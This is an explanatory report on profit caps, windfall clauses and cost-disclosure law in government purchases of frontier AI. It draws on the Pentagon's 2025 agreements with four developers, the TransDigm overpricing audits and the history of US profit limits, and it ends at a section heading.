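# Windfall clauses and profit caps in government contracts for frontier AI

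## How governments buy frontier AI and what counts as an excess return

Windfall clauses and profit caps are contract terms that limit what a company keeps when it sells to the state. A profit cap limits the profit a supplier may earn on a contract, as a share of its costs, of the price or of the capital it uses. A windfall clause commits a company in advance to give up part of any profit above a very high threshold. Both have been discussed for frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time and the services built on them. A developer sells the same general-purpose model to many kinds of customer for many tasks, so the model that drafts a bank's letters may also summarise intelligence reports. Only a handful of companies make frontier models. They set their own prices, and the governments that buy from them often do not know what the service costs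 to provide.

### Who keeps a cost saving

Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays a sum agreed in advance, whatever the work costs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it pays the supplier's allowable costs plus a fee. Under a usage-based contract, it pays a rate for each unit it uses. For AI, the unit is usually a user's monthly licence or a token, which is a fragment of text that the model reads or writes.

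Suppose an agency wants a model to process a million case files in a year. Both sides expect the work to cost the supplier $9 million and agree on a profit of $1 million, so the price is $10 a file. The supplier's engineers then find a cheaper way to run the model, and the cost falls from $9 to $7 a file.

| Contract | Government pays | Supplier's cost | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both sides expected | $10 million | $9 million | $1 million |
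| Fixed price | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |
| Cost plus a fixed fee | $8 million | $7 million | $1 million |
| Usage-based, a million files | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |
| Usage-based, two million files | $20 million | $14 million | $6 million |

The supplier keeps the $2 million saving under a fixed price, and the government keeps it under cost reimbursement. Usage-based pricing works like a fixed price on each unit, so the supplier keeps the saving until the parties renegotiate the rate, and the gain grows with use. If the million files instead cost $12 million to process, the fixed-price supplier loses $2 million, while under cost reimbursement the government pays $13 million, including the supplier's fee. A fixed price therefore gives the supplier a much stronger reason to cut costs than cost reimbursement does.

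Governments tend to fix the price when they know what they want and to reimburse costs when they can't predict how the work will go. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), from the Department of War (a name the Department of Defense now also uses), lists examples of both. The Air Force gave Borsight, a Utah company, a fixed-price contract worth up to $2.18 billion for new avionics in its training aircraft, after 12 firms made offers. The Navy agreed to pay American Electronic Warfare Associates, the only bidder, its costs plus a fixed fee, about $467 million in total, for aircraft research and testing. The same list includes the first of the frontier AI agreements described below.

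Civilian agencies increasingly pay for AI by usage. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced discounted, consumption-based access to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), public bodies pay no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, and get half off usage. The year before, GSA (2025) had announced an offer of ChatGPT at $1 per agency. Such discounts are taken from the seller's own list price, so in the example above, an agency paying $5 a file instead of $10 would still not know whether the file cost the supplier $1 or $7.

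### Profit, return on capital and excess return

Accounting profit is revenue minus the costs that a company's books assign to a period or a contract. The fixed-price supplier in the example makes an accounting profit of $3 million, which is 30% of the price and 43% of the cost. Return on capital divides that profit by the money the supplier had to tie up to earn it. The return for the year is 10% if the service needed $30 million of servers and software, and 100% if it needed $3 million. The choice of denominator matters when drafting a profit cap because 10% of cost and 10% of capital can be very different sums.

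Neither measure shows whether the supplier earned too much. That depends on whether it made an excess return, which is profit beyond what was needed to get it to invest and supply, given the risk it faced when it committed the money. The risk at that time is the most important part of the definition, as a worked example shows.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model that has one chance in four of succeeding and is worthless otherwise. Investors want an expected return of 25% before they will fund a venture like this, so the expected payoff has to be $1.25 billion. Success must then bring in $5 billion, net of running costs, because a quarter of $5 billion is $1.25 billion. In general, if the investment is *I*, the required return is *r* and the chance of success is *p*, and failure pays nothing, then a success has to pay

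*I* × (1 + *r*) / *p*

and only what comes in above that amount is excess.

Now suppose the model succeeds and brings in exactly $5 billion. The accounts show a profit of $4 billion on an outlay of $1 billion, a return of 400%, and none of it is excess. Had the chance of success been one in two, $2.5 billion would have been enough, and half of the $5 billion would be excess. The accounts are identical in both cases because they don't record *p*, which is estimated before the outcome is known. Afterward, a seller defending its price will remember *p* as low, and a buyer attacking that price will remember it as high.

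The return that investors expected differs from the return that the accounts later show, and people arguing about AI profits often confuse the two. Governments can easily do this because they buy from the developers whose models worked, so they see the 400% return and not the ventures that lost everything. If all buyers together limited the successful developer's takings to $2 billion, it would still double its money, but the expected payoff at the outset would be $500 million on a stake of $1 billion, and no investor who foresaw the limit would invest.

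The opposite mistake is also possible. A developer that is losing money overall because it is spending heavily on its next model may still charge one government customer far more than it needed to. "Invest and supply" also covers two different thresholds. Once a model exists, any price above the cost of running it makes one more customer worth supplying, but prices barely above that cost would never repay the investment in training. Training is a joint cost that cannot be traced to any one customer, so the share a government should pay cannot be determined from the accounts alone.

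### What US law lets the buyer see

Since 1962, American procurement law has addressed the problem of government buyers who cannot see a contractor's costs. In the late 1950s the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that defence contractors were overcharging when they negotiated contracts without competition. Congress reviewed 53 of the office's reports, which together identified more than $60 million in increased costs, and passed the Truth in Negotiations Act. It is now officially called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act, though most practitioners still say TINA.

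The act applies to negotiated contracts above a certain value that lack price competition. Before agreeing on a price, the contractor must give the government its cost or pricing data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If the data later prove defective, the government can reduce the price and claim interest. It must show that the data were wrong and that it relied on them to its loss, but it does not have to prove that the contractor intended to deceive. In 2024, the missile and radar maker Raytheon reached a $950 million settlement, of which $428 million resolved allegations of defective pricing.

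The act gives the government information about a contractor's costs but does not limit profit. A contractor that discloses its costs honestly may keep whatever margin it can negotiate, and the government can recover money only if the disclosure was faulty. A profit cap that measures profit against cost would need the same information.

Contractors need not certify their costs where there is adequate price competition, where a law or regulation sets the price, or where the head of the purchasing office grants a waiver in exceptional circumstances. The exemption that matters most for AI is the commercial-product exemption, which covers products and services already on sale in the open market. Its rationale is that the market has already tested the price, so an official can compare the quote with what other customers pay. This is less persuasive for a product with only a few makers than for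 one like office chairs, because the open-market price may itself include an excess return. If it does, a government that matches that price is overpaying along with the other customers.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, narrowed the cost-data law in two ways. One change raised the contract value above which certified data is due from $2.5 million to $10 million, for contracts entered into after 30 June 2026 (Inside Government Contracts, *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect*, 2026).

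The other change probably matters more for AI. Section 1826 of the act exempts "nontraditional defense contractors" from submitting certified cost data and from the federal rules on which costs a contractor may charge. Officials could previously choose whether to grant such relief. *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor*, by the contracting consultancy Redstone GCI, notes that the exemption is now mandatory and has no dollar threshold, though the detailed rules were still pending when it was published.

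A large, established firm can count as "nontraditional", because the test concerns accounting history, not size. Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025) describes a nontraditional contractor as a firm that is not performing, and for at least a year has not performed, a defence contract subject to the full Cost Accounting Standards, the government's rules for how contractors record and allocate costs. Most suppliers meet this test. According to a Federal News Network report summarised in PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, the NDAA change could affect more than 90% of the defence industrial base. BRG's *New Year, New Rules for Department of War Contractors* names software and artificial intelligence firms among the likely beneficiaries.

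For these firms, the main test becomes "price reasonableness – not cost allowability", according to the National Law Review. Officials can still ask whether a price is in line with the market, but they lose the right to a certified account of the costs behind it. The same article warns that nontraditional status depends on the facts of each contract, especially for companies with several affiliates. This could matter for Google, which contracts through a separate company, Google Public Sector. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* described OpenAI and Anthropic as nontraditional government contractors in 2025, before the new exemption existed.

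A government buying frontier AI may lack cost data for several reasons at once. The model is on sale to the public, the seller may be nontraditional, the order may be under $10 million, and there may have been a competition. If one of these exemptions were removed, the seller still would not have to disclose its costs as long as another applied.

### The Pentagon's 2025 agreements

The best-documented frontier AI purchases are four agreements that the Pentagon made in the summer of 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The OpenAI award came first, on 16 June, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced all four on 14 July. CDAO (2025) described the agreements as part of a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI.

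The Department of War notice describes the OpenAI deal as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", and the other awards took the same form. "Fixed amount" means that the government pays agreed sums and does not reimburse costs. An other transaction agreement lets the Pentagon develop prototypes without the standard federal contract terms. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that these agreements rely on contracting officials to work out the conditions of each deal. The ordinary duty to certify costs does not automatically apply to them, so it did not cover these deals even before Congress passed the 2026 exemption.

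The Pentagon committed very little of the headline figure. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, whereas an obligation is money it has legally committed. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 when it announced the $200 million OpenAI award. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract database's entry for that agreement, still showed a total of $2.0 million at the end of March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and the recorded potential value had risen by one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same $1,999,998 for Anthropic as of August 2025. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* and *HQ08832590015* list that amount for Google and for AIQ Phase LLC, presumably the entity through which xAI contracted. The four obligations total about $8 million, or 1% of the $800 million in ceilings.

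The OpenAI and Anthropic entries also classify each company as a large business, list its participation as nontraditional, and mark its agreement as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards.

An $8 million commitment leaves little room for a significant excess return. Larger returns are more likely to come from the contracts that follow a prototype. In an example from outside AI, the Pentagon's notice of 16 June reported that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had received a contract worth up to $96 million to install wireless networks for civilian mariners. The contract was sole-source, or awarded without competition, under a rule that allows this for production work following a prototype agreement. The parties had not yet settled its final terms. A frontier AI prototype could also lead to a much larger contract awarded without further competition.

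There are signs of such growth. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies for use on its classified networks (Whitford, 2026, *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight*). It also pays for models by other routes: CDAO was already giving staff access through existing data platforms and an Army workspace run on software from another firm, Ask Sage. Spending through an intermediary may not appear under the developer's name, so the four database entries show only the minimum the Pentagon pays these companies.

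In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages on the four agreements, many of them heavily redacted, which it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They add little about payment. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* repeats the $200 million ceilings but reports no unit prices, cost breakdowns or profit rates. Besides access to a model, the companies must provide briefings, training seminars, simulated crisis exercises, forecasts of AI risks and advice on the Pentagon's own AI strategy. Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI also places engineers with military units. The commercial-product exemption relies on comparison with a commercial subscription, which is difficult for a bundle like this.

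One of the released papers describes OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing in the release is marked as a draft. The dispute is about refusals, not money, but it means that the released papers may include terms that are not in force and omit some that are.

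### Federal spending and the missing clause

Federal spending on AI of all kinds is much larger than these agreements. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), a study of contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, found that obligations grew from $675 million in its 2024 count to $7.2 billion in 2026. Over the same period, the contracts' potential value if agencies use every option rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. (*From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a 2026 follow-up by Denford, Dawson and Desouza, gives $355 million for 2024, but the 966% growth it reports matches only the $675 million figure.) The 2026 count covers 1,743 contracts at 28 agencies. Defense holds 1,319 of them and 98.9% of the potential value, about $90.7 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026), which summarises the same research.

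These totals are a poor guide to what frontier developers earn. Nearly all the spending falls in two industry categories that IBM describes as technical and advisory services, and the totals do not show how much of it reaches the companies that train models. The $91.8 billion is a sum of ceilings, of which agencies had committed about 8%.

As of December 2026, no known government contract for frontier AI contains a profit cap, a windfall clause or a clawback (a term or law that makes a supplier repay profit later found to exceed a limit). The $200 million ceilings limit how much the government may spend, but not how much of that the supplier may keep as profit. The contract language that OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) concerns domestic surveillance and which parts of the department may use its services. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which ended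 with the company refusing to sign a follow-up deal, was also about permitted uses.

The redacted text could still contain such a clause, since the government justified some of the redactions by corporate confidentiality, but this seems unlikely. Capping profit as a share of cost requires tracking costs, and the Pentagon used fixed-amount agreements and exempted at least two of the suppliers from the accounting standards that would have made that tracking possible.

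There are four main positions on what governments should do about suppliers' profits. Supporters of profit caps want the contract to limit what a supplier may earn. They argue that a buyer with few sellers to choose from and no cost data cannot bargain the price down. Others would leave ordinary profits alone and give the public a share only of very large gains, on terms both sides accept before anyone knows whether the gains will come. Opponents of both argue that successful developers' high returns pay for the failures, and that limiting those returns will reduce investment and leave governments with fewer willing suppliers. A fourth group would rather governments hire and train officials who know the technology well enough to judge a price, write a better contract and avoid lock-in, where changing supplier is so expensive that the current supplier can raise its price.

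## The case for limiting suppliers' profits

Supporters of limiting suppliers' profits make three arguments. First, a government that can buy from only one seller has no way to bargain. Second, the public often paid for part of the research behind a product, or carried part of the risk, and so has a claim on what the product earns. Third, taxpayers, unlike other customers, cannot refuse to pay. These arguments support different remedies, and some fit frontier AI much better than others.

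### The captive buyer

The argument about sole suppliers has the most evidence behind it. In outline:

1. A buyer who needs a product that only one company makes must pay that company's price or go without.
2. Governments often cannot go without. An air force needs its aircraft to fly, and an agency must provide the services that the law requires.
3. With no rival to undercut it, the seller can charge far more than the product costs to make.
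4. The contract or the law should therefore hold the seller's profit down, since competition will not.

The standard American example is TransDigm, an aircraft-parts company. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021), TransDigm considers up to 400 companies a year and usually buys two or three, looking for makers of specialised parts that nobody else produces. It then encourages them to charge what customers will pay instead of adding a margin to cost. Parts makers compete when an aircraft is designed, but the winner often becomes the only source of spares, some of which sell for 45 to 60 years.

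The auditors found 46 parts that the Pentagon had bought both in the five years before TransDigm took over their maker and in the five years after. Of these, 44 cost more at the first purchase after the takeover. The price of one battery charger had been rising by 2.3% a year, then rose by 60.4% in one year. A coupling cost about 58 times as much in 2017 as it had in 1991, two years before its maker changed owners. The auditors did not adjust these figures for inflation or the cost of materials, though neither could explain a rise as large as the coupling's.

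### What the auditors measured

The DoD Office of Inspector General reported on purchases from TransDigm in 2006. It audited the company's prices in *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) and again in 2021.

| | 2019 audit | 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
| Sample | 47 parts, 113 contracts, $29.7 million | 107 parts, 153 contracts, $38.3 million |
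| Parts with profit above 15% of cost | 46 of 47 | 105 of the 106 with cost data |
| Highest profit, as a share of cost | 4,451% | 3,866% |
| Total above the 15% line | $16.1 million | at least $20.8 million |
| Contracts on which TransDigm refused officials' requests for cost data | 15 of 16 | 25 of 27 |
| Repaid | $16.1 million | nothing by 2025 |

The auditors took TransDigm's own figures for what each part cost to make, added 15%, and counted any amount charged above that as excess profit. According to *Presidential Power over Defense Contracts* (Ring, 2024), one part, a linear actuating cap, cost $189 to make. With 15% added, the price would have been $217, but the Pentagon paid $7,495. The article, which argues that the president can already reclaim such profits, also cites a seal for the Osprey aircraft that cost $125 to make and sold for more than $1,600.

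The 15% figure comes from federal purchasing rules, which cap fees at that level on certain cost-reimbursement research contracts. No such limit applied to TransDigm's contracts, which were all fixed-price. In 2019 the auditors checked the figure against eight contracts for similar parts whose sellers had certified their costs, and found an average profit of 13.9%.

Officials had followed the rules and judged every one of these prices fair and reasonable. On 104 of the 153 contracts in the later sample, they compared the price with what the government had paid before. One official approved a coupling in January 2018 because it cost the same as in May 2017, but both prices included a profit of about 1,700%. Another recorded a saving of $53,125 on a purchase that, by the auditors' measure, contained $141,749 of excess profit. Competing bids could also mislead officials. Four other companies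 bid to supply one part, but all four planned to buy it from TransDigm.

### Why the Pentagon could only ask for the money back

The cost-data law did not apply to any of the 153 contracts in the later audit because they were all too small. The threshold was $750,000 until July 2018 and $2 million after that, while most of TransDigm's Pentagon contracts were worth less than $50,000. Below the threshold, officials may ask for cost data, but the seller can refuse. The threshold is now $10 million, so the law would cover even fewer such contracts today.

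The 2019 audit confirmed that both TransDigm and the officials had complied with the law, according to Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019). The watchdog group POGO (2022) explains that the government can recover money for defective pricing only on contracts that the cost-data law covers. It has to rely on suppliers' goodwill for all other contracts.

That worked once, in May 2019, when TransDigm agreed to return the $16.1 million about a week after a critical House hearing and sent a first cheque for $11.5 million. The company had earlier resisted because a refund might look like an admission of wrongdoing, Federal News Network reported in *TransDigm agrees to reimburse Pentagon following allegations of price gouging*. In January 2022 the Pentagon sent 31 letters requesting the $20.8 million from the 2021 audit. Maloney and Grassley (2022), the Democratic chair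 of the House oversight committee and a Republican senator, wrote that TransDigm had paid nothing by mid-March. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not "compel TransDigm to provide a voluntary refund", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon Contractor Accused of Overcharges Is Pursued by Lawmakers*. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most military spare parts, told CBS News that the money had still not arrived in 2025 (*Congress scrutinized this CEO's company 6 years ago*).

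Better information might not have been enough either. In the hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Price Gouging in Military Contracts* (2022), the Pentagon's head of pricing, John Tenaglia, supported changing the law to give officials cost data, but said they would still struggle to negotiate with a sole supplier who refused to yield. Supporters of limits see this as the reason to cap profit as well as require disclosure, because an official who knows that a part costs $189 still has to buy it from the same supplier.

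### TransDigm's replies

TransDigm's chief executive, Kevin Stein, told the committee that the 15% line was arbitrary. The supplier pays for any overrun under a fixed-price contract, so a fee designed for contracts on which the government pays for overruns is a poor benchmark. The auditors wrote that they were not proposing 15% as a ceiling for fixed-price contracts. Stein also said that the Pentagon had bought only 13 of one coupling in five years, which makes production expensive, and that the Pentagon paid on average 25% less than commercial customers for parts with civilian equivalents. That discount is weak evidence that TransDigm's prices were fair if the company is also the only source for those commercial customers.

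Stein's complaint about the accounting has more substance. He said the auditors had left out nearly $10 million in federal taxes and interest. Counting these as costs, and allowing a 15% profit on them, would reduce the excess by about $11.5 million, to roughly $9 million. But income tax is a charge on profit, and TransDigm borrowed heavily to buy the companies whose prices it then raised. Tenaglia asked whether taxpayers should have to pay for such takeovers.

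TransDigm's *Response to Report DODIG-2024-092* (2024) argues more generally that a contractor who earns more profit can still be the better deal for the government. In its example, one contractor spends $85 and charges $100, while another spends $65 and charges $96, making about twice the profit at a lower price. This is a good objection to judging a price by the profit in it. But the comparison requires a second contractor, and TransDigm was the only manufacturer of 94 of the 107 parts in the later sample.

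Neither audit measured an excess return, because neither took account of the risk behind the original investment. TransDigm's founder, Nicholas Howley, told the committee that parts makers pay for their own engineering and tooling and do not always win the design competition. High margins on spares may partly repay that spending. This does not easily explain why prices jumped after takeovers, since the previous owners had designed the parts long before and were selling them for less. The original owners might have invested partly in the hope of selling to a company like TransDigm, but then the takeover price includes the value of future price rises. In 2020, 43% of TransDigm's assets, or $7.9 billion, was goodwill, the amount it had paid for companies above the recorded value of what they owned. A cap on return on capital could fail to limit these price rises if it counted goodwill as capital,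 because a company that has paid in full for the power to raise prices may earn only an ordinary return on what it paid.

It is unclear how common such pricing is. Ring estimates that the Pentagon could be overpaying by at least $15 billion a year if TransDigm's pricing is typical of defence contractors, but it probably isn't. Members of Congress asked for the audits because they already suspected the company, and the Defense Logistics Agency awarded 77% of its contract dollars competitively in the year before the hearing. But the problem extends beyond one company. Since 1998, at least nine of the Inspector General's reports have described sellers, including Bell Helicopter and the brake maker Meggitt, withholding cost data.

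### Defence contractors compared with commercial firms

In April 2023, the Pentagon published a contract finance study of the defense industry as a whole. The study covered 20 years and was the first comprehensive one of its kind since 1985, according to the Department of Defense (2023). Army Technology's *US Pentagon must create a level playing field for subcontractors* reports that major contractors did better than comparable commercial firms on eight of nine financial measures, including return on assets, return on equity and total return to shareholders. Their total return to shareholders also beat the S&P 500.

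Contractors often point out that their operating margins are lower than those of commercial firms. POGO's *Defense Industry Crying Wolf on Its Finances* dismisses this as whining. The margins can be lower and the complaint still unjustified, because the Pentagon pays its main contractors while work is under way, so they tie up less of their own money. A contractor that earns $8 on a $100 sale and needs $40 of capital earns a 20% return on that capital. A commercial firm that earns $12 on the same sale and needs $100 of capital earns 12%. A cap on profit as a share of price would restrict the commercial firm more, even though the contractor earns a higher return.

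The study is weaker evidence for limits than their supporters might hope. It did not assess profit policy in depth, and it concluded that the Pentagon did not need to change how it sets profit targets, according to HSToday, a security news site. GAO notes that subcontractors saw less of the cash-flow benefit than the main contractors did. Comparing returns also leaves out risk, although an industry with one dependable customer that pays early would seem to carry less risk than most.

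Little of this applies to frontier AI. Developers raise private money for their chips and data centres, and the Pentagon committed very little under its 2025 agreements. If developers earn high returns on capital, it is not because the government pays them early.

### Rival models and shared chips

An official choosing a frontier model is in a much stronger position than one who needs a coupling for a grounded aircraft. The Pentagon has agreements with several competing developers and had other suppliers to turn to when Anthropic refused its terms. As long as several models can do the same job, the government does not have to accept one seller's price.

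Supporters of limits answer that this may not last beyond the first purchase. TransDigm's parts also began with a competition. An agency that has built its software around one model, trained its staff on it and had it approved for sensitive work may find it expensive to switch. Agencies can also award a production contract after a prototype without holding a new competition. *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* (Sinha, 2025) argues more broadly that only a handful of vendors can meet the terms of large government technology projects, and that governments that depend on these vendors let them define what the state should buy. Sinha uses digital identity systems as the main example but warns that the European Commission is repeating the mistake with AI.

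They also point to the companies that supply the developers. In early 2024, Nvidia held 80–95% of the market for designing AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing, according to Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*. The cloud companies had also invested heavily in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If rival developers all depend on the same few suppliers, an agency could receive several offers that all include the same inflated cost, as with the four bidders who planned to buy their part from TransDigm.

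This is a serious concern, but a cap on the developer's profit would not address it. Suppose running a model costs $7 per case file and a contract allows a profit of 10% of cost, so the price is $7.70. If a dominant chipmaker then raises its prices, adding $2 to the cost, the capped price rises to $9.90. The government pays the chipmaker's extra profit in full, and the developer's own profit rises by 20 cents. A limit would have to apply to the chipmaker, which may have no contract with the government.

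Eyre's paper recommends that agencies use more than one cloud provider, ban the fees that providers charge for moving data out, and require suppliers to treat outside customers as well as their own divisions. It does not propose capping profits. These terms make it easier to leave a supplier that raises prices. Concentration is therefore a good reason to put these terms in AI contracts now, but it is a reason for a profit cap only where an agency can no longer switch suppliers.

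### What the public has already paid for

The economist Mariana Mazzucato bases the case for limits on public risk-taking rather than monopoly. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argues that governments fund the early, most uncertain stages of major technologies, and that private investors tend to arrive once much of the risk has passed. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and voice recognition, all of which drew on public money. She reasons that those who carry the risk of an investment should share in its rewards, but that the public carried part of the risk and, apart from taxes, received little in return. She concludes that governments should attach conditions to their support and take a share of the gains.

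Mazzucato argues that large technology companies are good at avoiding taxes, which weakens the usual reply that successful companies repay the public by paying them. She suggests more direct ways for the state to share in success: keeping equity in companies it supports, making loans whose repayments rise with the borrower's income, and holding a stake in patents. The proceeds could go into a public fund that pays for the next round of research.

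In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023), Mazzucato and the economist Dani Rodrik group the conditions that governments can impose on companies by whether they require affordable access to the product, direct the company toward a public goal, give the state a share of profits, or make the company reinvest its earnings instead of paying them to shareholders. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2022), which Mazzucato wrote with Marietje Schaake and others, applies the same outlook to AI, arguing that governments should shape the technology as it develops rather than repair the damage afterward. A profit cap is only one of many tools that fit this approach.

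The argument is strongest when public support for a particular project can be measured. In the previous section's example, a risky $1 billion model had to bring in $5 billion if it succeeded. If a government grant covers an amount *G* of the investment, the payoff that private investors need falls to

(*I* − *G*) × (1 + *r*) / *p*

If a $200 million grant lowers the revenue investors need from a model to $4 billion, and the model still brings in $5 billion, the extra $1 billion is an excess return. The government would have received the same amount had it invested the $200 million on the same terms as everyone else. Mazzucato's claim that the public should share in the rewards then follows from ordinary investment arithmetic.

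Much of the public contribution to AI does not take this form. Public bodies supported academic research on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, for decades before it was profitable. But that research was published, so every developer could use it, and competition may lead developers to pass part of its value on to customers. No one can calculate how much the research contributed to one model, let alone to the service that one agency buys.

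Even if the public is owed something for that research, a government contract is an odd way to collect it. The developer uses the same research when it sells to banks and film studios. Suppose it has revenue of $20 billion, including $200 million from the government. A 10% cut in the government's price would recover $20 million, while a 1% royalty on all revenue would raise $200 million. A developer that sold nothing to the state would owe nothing under a contract cap, however much public research it had used. Mazzucato's argument therefore supports equity, royalties or taxes on the whole company more than it supports a profit limit on one contract.

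Some public contributions belong to a particular contract. An agency may pay for a prototype that the company later sells elsewhere, or its data may help to improve a commercial model. Eyre recommends that contracts forbid companies from using government data for anything beyond the service the agency is buying. An agency willing to allow wider use could charge for it, through a lower price or a share of later sales. Such a charge would be easier to defend than a general cap, because both sides would know what the public had contributed.

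### Taxpayers who cannot refuse

Private customers can usually refuse to pay a price they think is outrageous, but taxpayers have to fund government purchases even if they object to them or never use the service. Officials therefore have a duty to pay no more than is needed to secure the supply. Any profit above that level takes money from taxpayers without giving them anything in return, so the government should refuse to pay it. Senator Charles Grassley appealed to this idea in the TransDigm case when he objected to spending tax dollars on a part that "costs peanuts to make".

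This argument applies whether an AI supplier has a monopoly or many rivals. A bank may accept a market price for a model that includes a large excess return for the supplier, because the bank's owners chose to spend the money. On this view, a government should not simply pay the same price.

But the duty to taxpayers concerns the price, and limiting profit does not always lower it. If the cost of processing a case file falls from $9 to $7, a profit limit of 10% of cost brings the price down to $7.70. But if the limit leaves the supplier no reason to look for the saving, the cost stays at $9 and the agency pays $9.90. Taxpayers would be better off paying $9 to a supplier with no profit limit who had found the saving and kept $2 as profit. For a part like the $189 cap, however, the possible saving far exceeds any plausible loss of efficiency. Ring calculates that at a 15% margin, the Pentagon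 could have bought 33 more parts for the price of one.

Some supporters object to suppliers getting rich from public money. Carolyn Maloney opened the 2022 hearing by noting that Howley had received more than $68 million in 2020 while his company was overcharging the military. If taxes should not fund private fortunes, the size of the profit matters even when the price is good. But a government that acted on this principle would sometimes have to reject the cheaper offer because the seller would profit too much, and taxpayers would pay the difference.

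## How profit caps and clawbacks work in defence contracts

The Pentagon could ask TransDigm to return $20.8 million but could not force it to. American officials had stronger powers for most of the period from 1934 to 1981. Congress first limited profits on naval ships and aircraft to a fixed percentage, and later created a board that could order a company to repay any profit it considered excessive. Britain still regulates profit on defence contracts awarded without competition, under a law passed in 2014.

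### Percentage limits on ships and aircraft

Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act in March 1934 to build the US Navy up to the size arms treaties then allowed. Many Americans believed arms makers had grown rich on the First World War, and Congress attached a profit limit to the building programme.

A company that built a naval vessel or aircraft, or part of one, under a contract worth more than $10,000 could keep a profit of at most 10% of the contract price. When it finished the work, it had to report its costs and profit under oath and pay the Treasury any profit above the limit. It also had to open its books to government inspectors and put the same terms into its subcontracts, and it could not split an order into small contracts to stay under the threshold. Because the limit was a share of price, it allowed a profit of up to 11.1% of cost.

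Congress changed the terms several times in the next six years. From 1936 a company could pool the contracts it completed in a year and carry a loss forward to the next year. In 1939 Congress raised the profit limit for aircraft to 12% and extended it to Army planes. In June 1940, as France fell, it cut the limits to 8%, and aircraft makers were reluctant to sign contracts on those terms. That October, Congress suspended the limits and introduced a general excess-profits tax on companies instead. The tax rate reached 95% in 1943.

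A single percentage cap on profit is fairly easy to apply once an auditor has established the costs, but it ignores how much capital a company uses and how much risk it takes. A shipyard that tied up its own money for four years and a workshop that the Navy paid in advance could both keep a 10% profit.

### Renegotiation

After the United States entered the Second World War, companies began making products that were new to them, in quantities nobody had ordered before. Neither they nor the government could estimate the costs well, so prices that looked sensible at signing often produced enormous profits once production became efficient. In April 1942 Congress gave the procurement departments the power to reopen prices and recover excessive profits. This process was called renegotiation, and companies had little choice about taking part.

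The wartime law expired at the end of 1945. Congress revived renegotiation in a limited form in 1948, and in 1951, during the Korean War, it gave the job to an independent Renegotiation Board. Under the Board, the process worked roughly as follows:

1. A company added up its sales for the year to the Pentagon and certain other agencies, including its sales as a subcontractor. If the total exceeded a minimum, which was $1 million for most of the Board's life, it filed a report.
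2. The company divided its revenue and costs between this government work and the rest of its business.
3. Board staff cleared most reports after a first review and sent the others to a regional board for a full study.
4. The regional board looked at the profit on all the government work together and decided how much of it, if any, was excessive.
5. The company could agree to a refund or contest it. If they could not agree, the Board issued an order, and the company could take the case to court, where a judge considered the whole question afresh.

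The fourth step is the main difference from a limit on each contract. A company that made $6 million on one contract and lost $4 million on another had a profit of $2 million for the Board to consider, so it could offset losses on some government contracts with gains on others. Pooling also caught companies that earned a lot through many small contracts. The Board would have added together TransDigm's small contracts, which fell outside the cost-data law.

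The Board had no formula for deciding what was excessive. Congress told it to give favourable recognition to efficiency, especially to companies that cut their costs and used materials and labour economically. It also had to weigh:

- whether costs and profits were reasonable, given the volume of production and what the company normally earned;
- the company's net worth, and how much of the capital it used was public or private;
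- the risk it had taken, including the risk of setting a low price;
- its contribution to the defence effort, including inventions and technical help to other companies;
- the character of the business, such as how complex the manufacturing was and how much work it subcontracted.

This list reflects the idea of an excess return much better than a fixed percentage does, because it includes both capital and risk. But the Board usually decided years after the company had committed its money, when the outcome was known and the original risk was open to dispute. Contractors complained that they could not find out in advance how much profit they would be allowed to keep. Some argued in court that Congress could not lawfully give officials such a vague power, but the Supreme Court upheld the wartime law in *Lichter v. United States* in 1948.

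The wartime boards recovered about $11 billion, but the Treasury's net gain was much smaller because companies would otherwise have paid wartime tax rates on much of that money. From 1951 onward, the Renegotiation Board identified just over $1 billion in excessive profits, before allowing for tax. Some companies voluntarily cut their prices or made refunds, perhaps because they expected a review, so the formal totals may understate the effect.

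### The exemption for commercial articles

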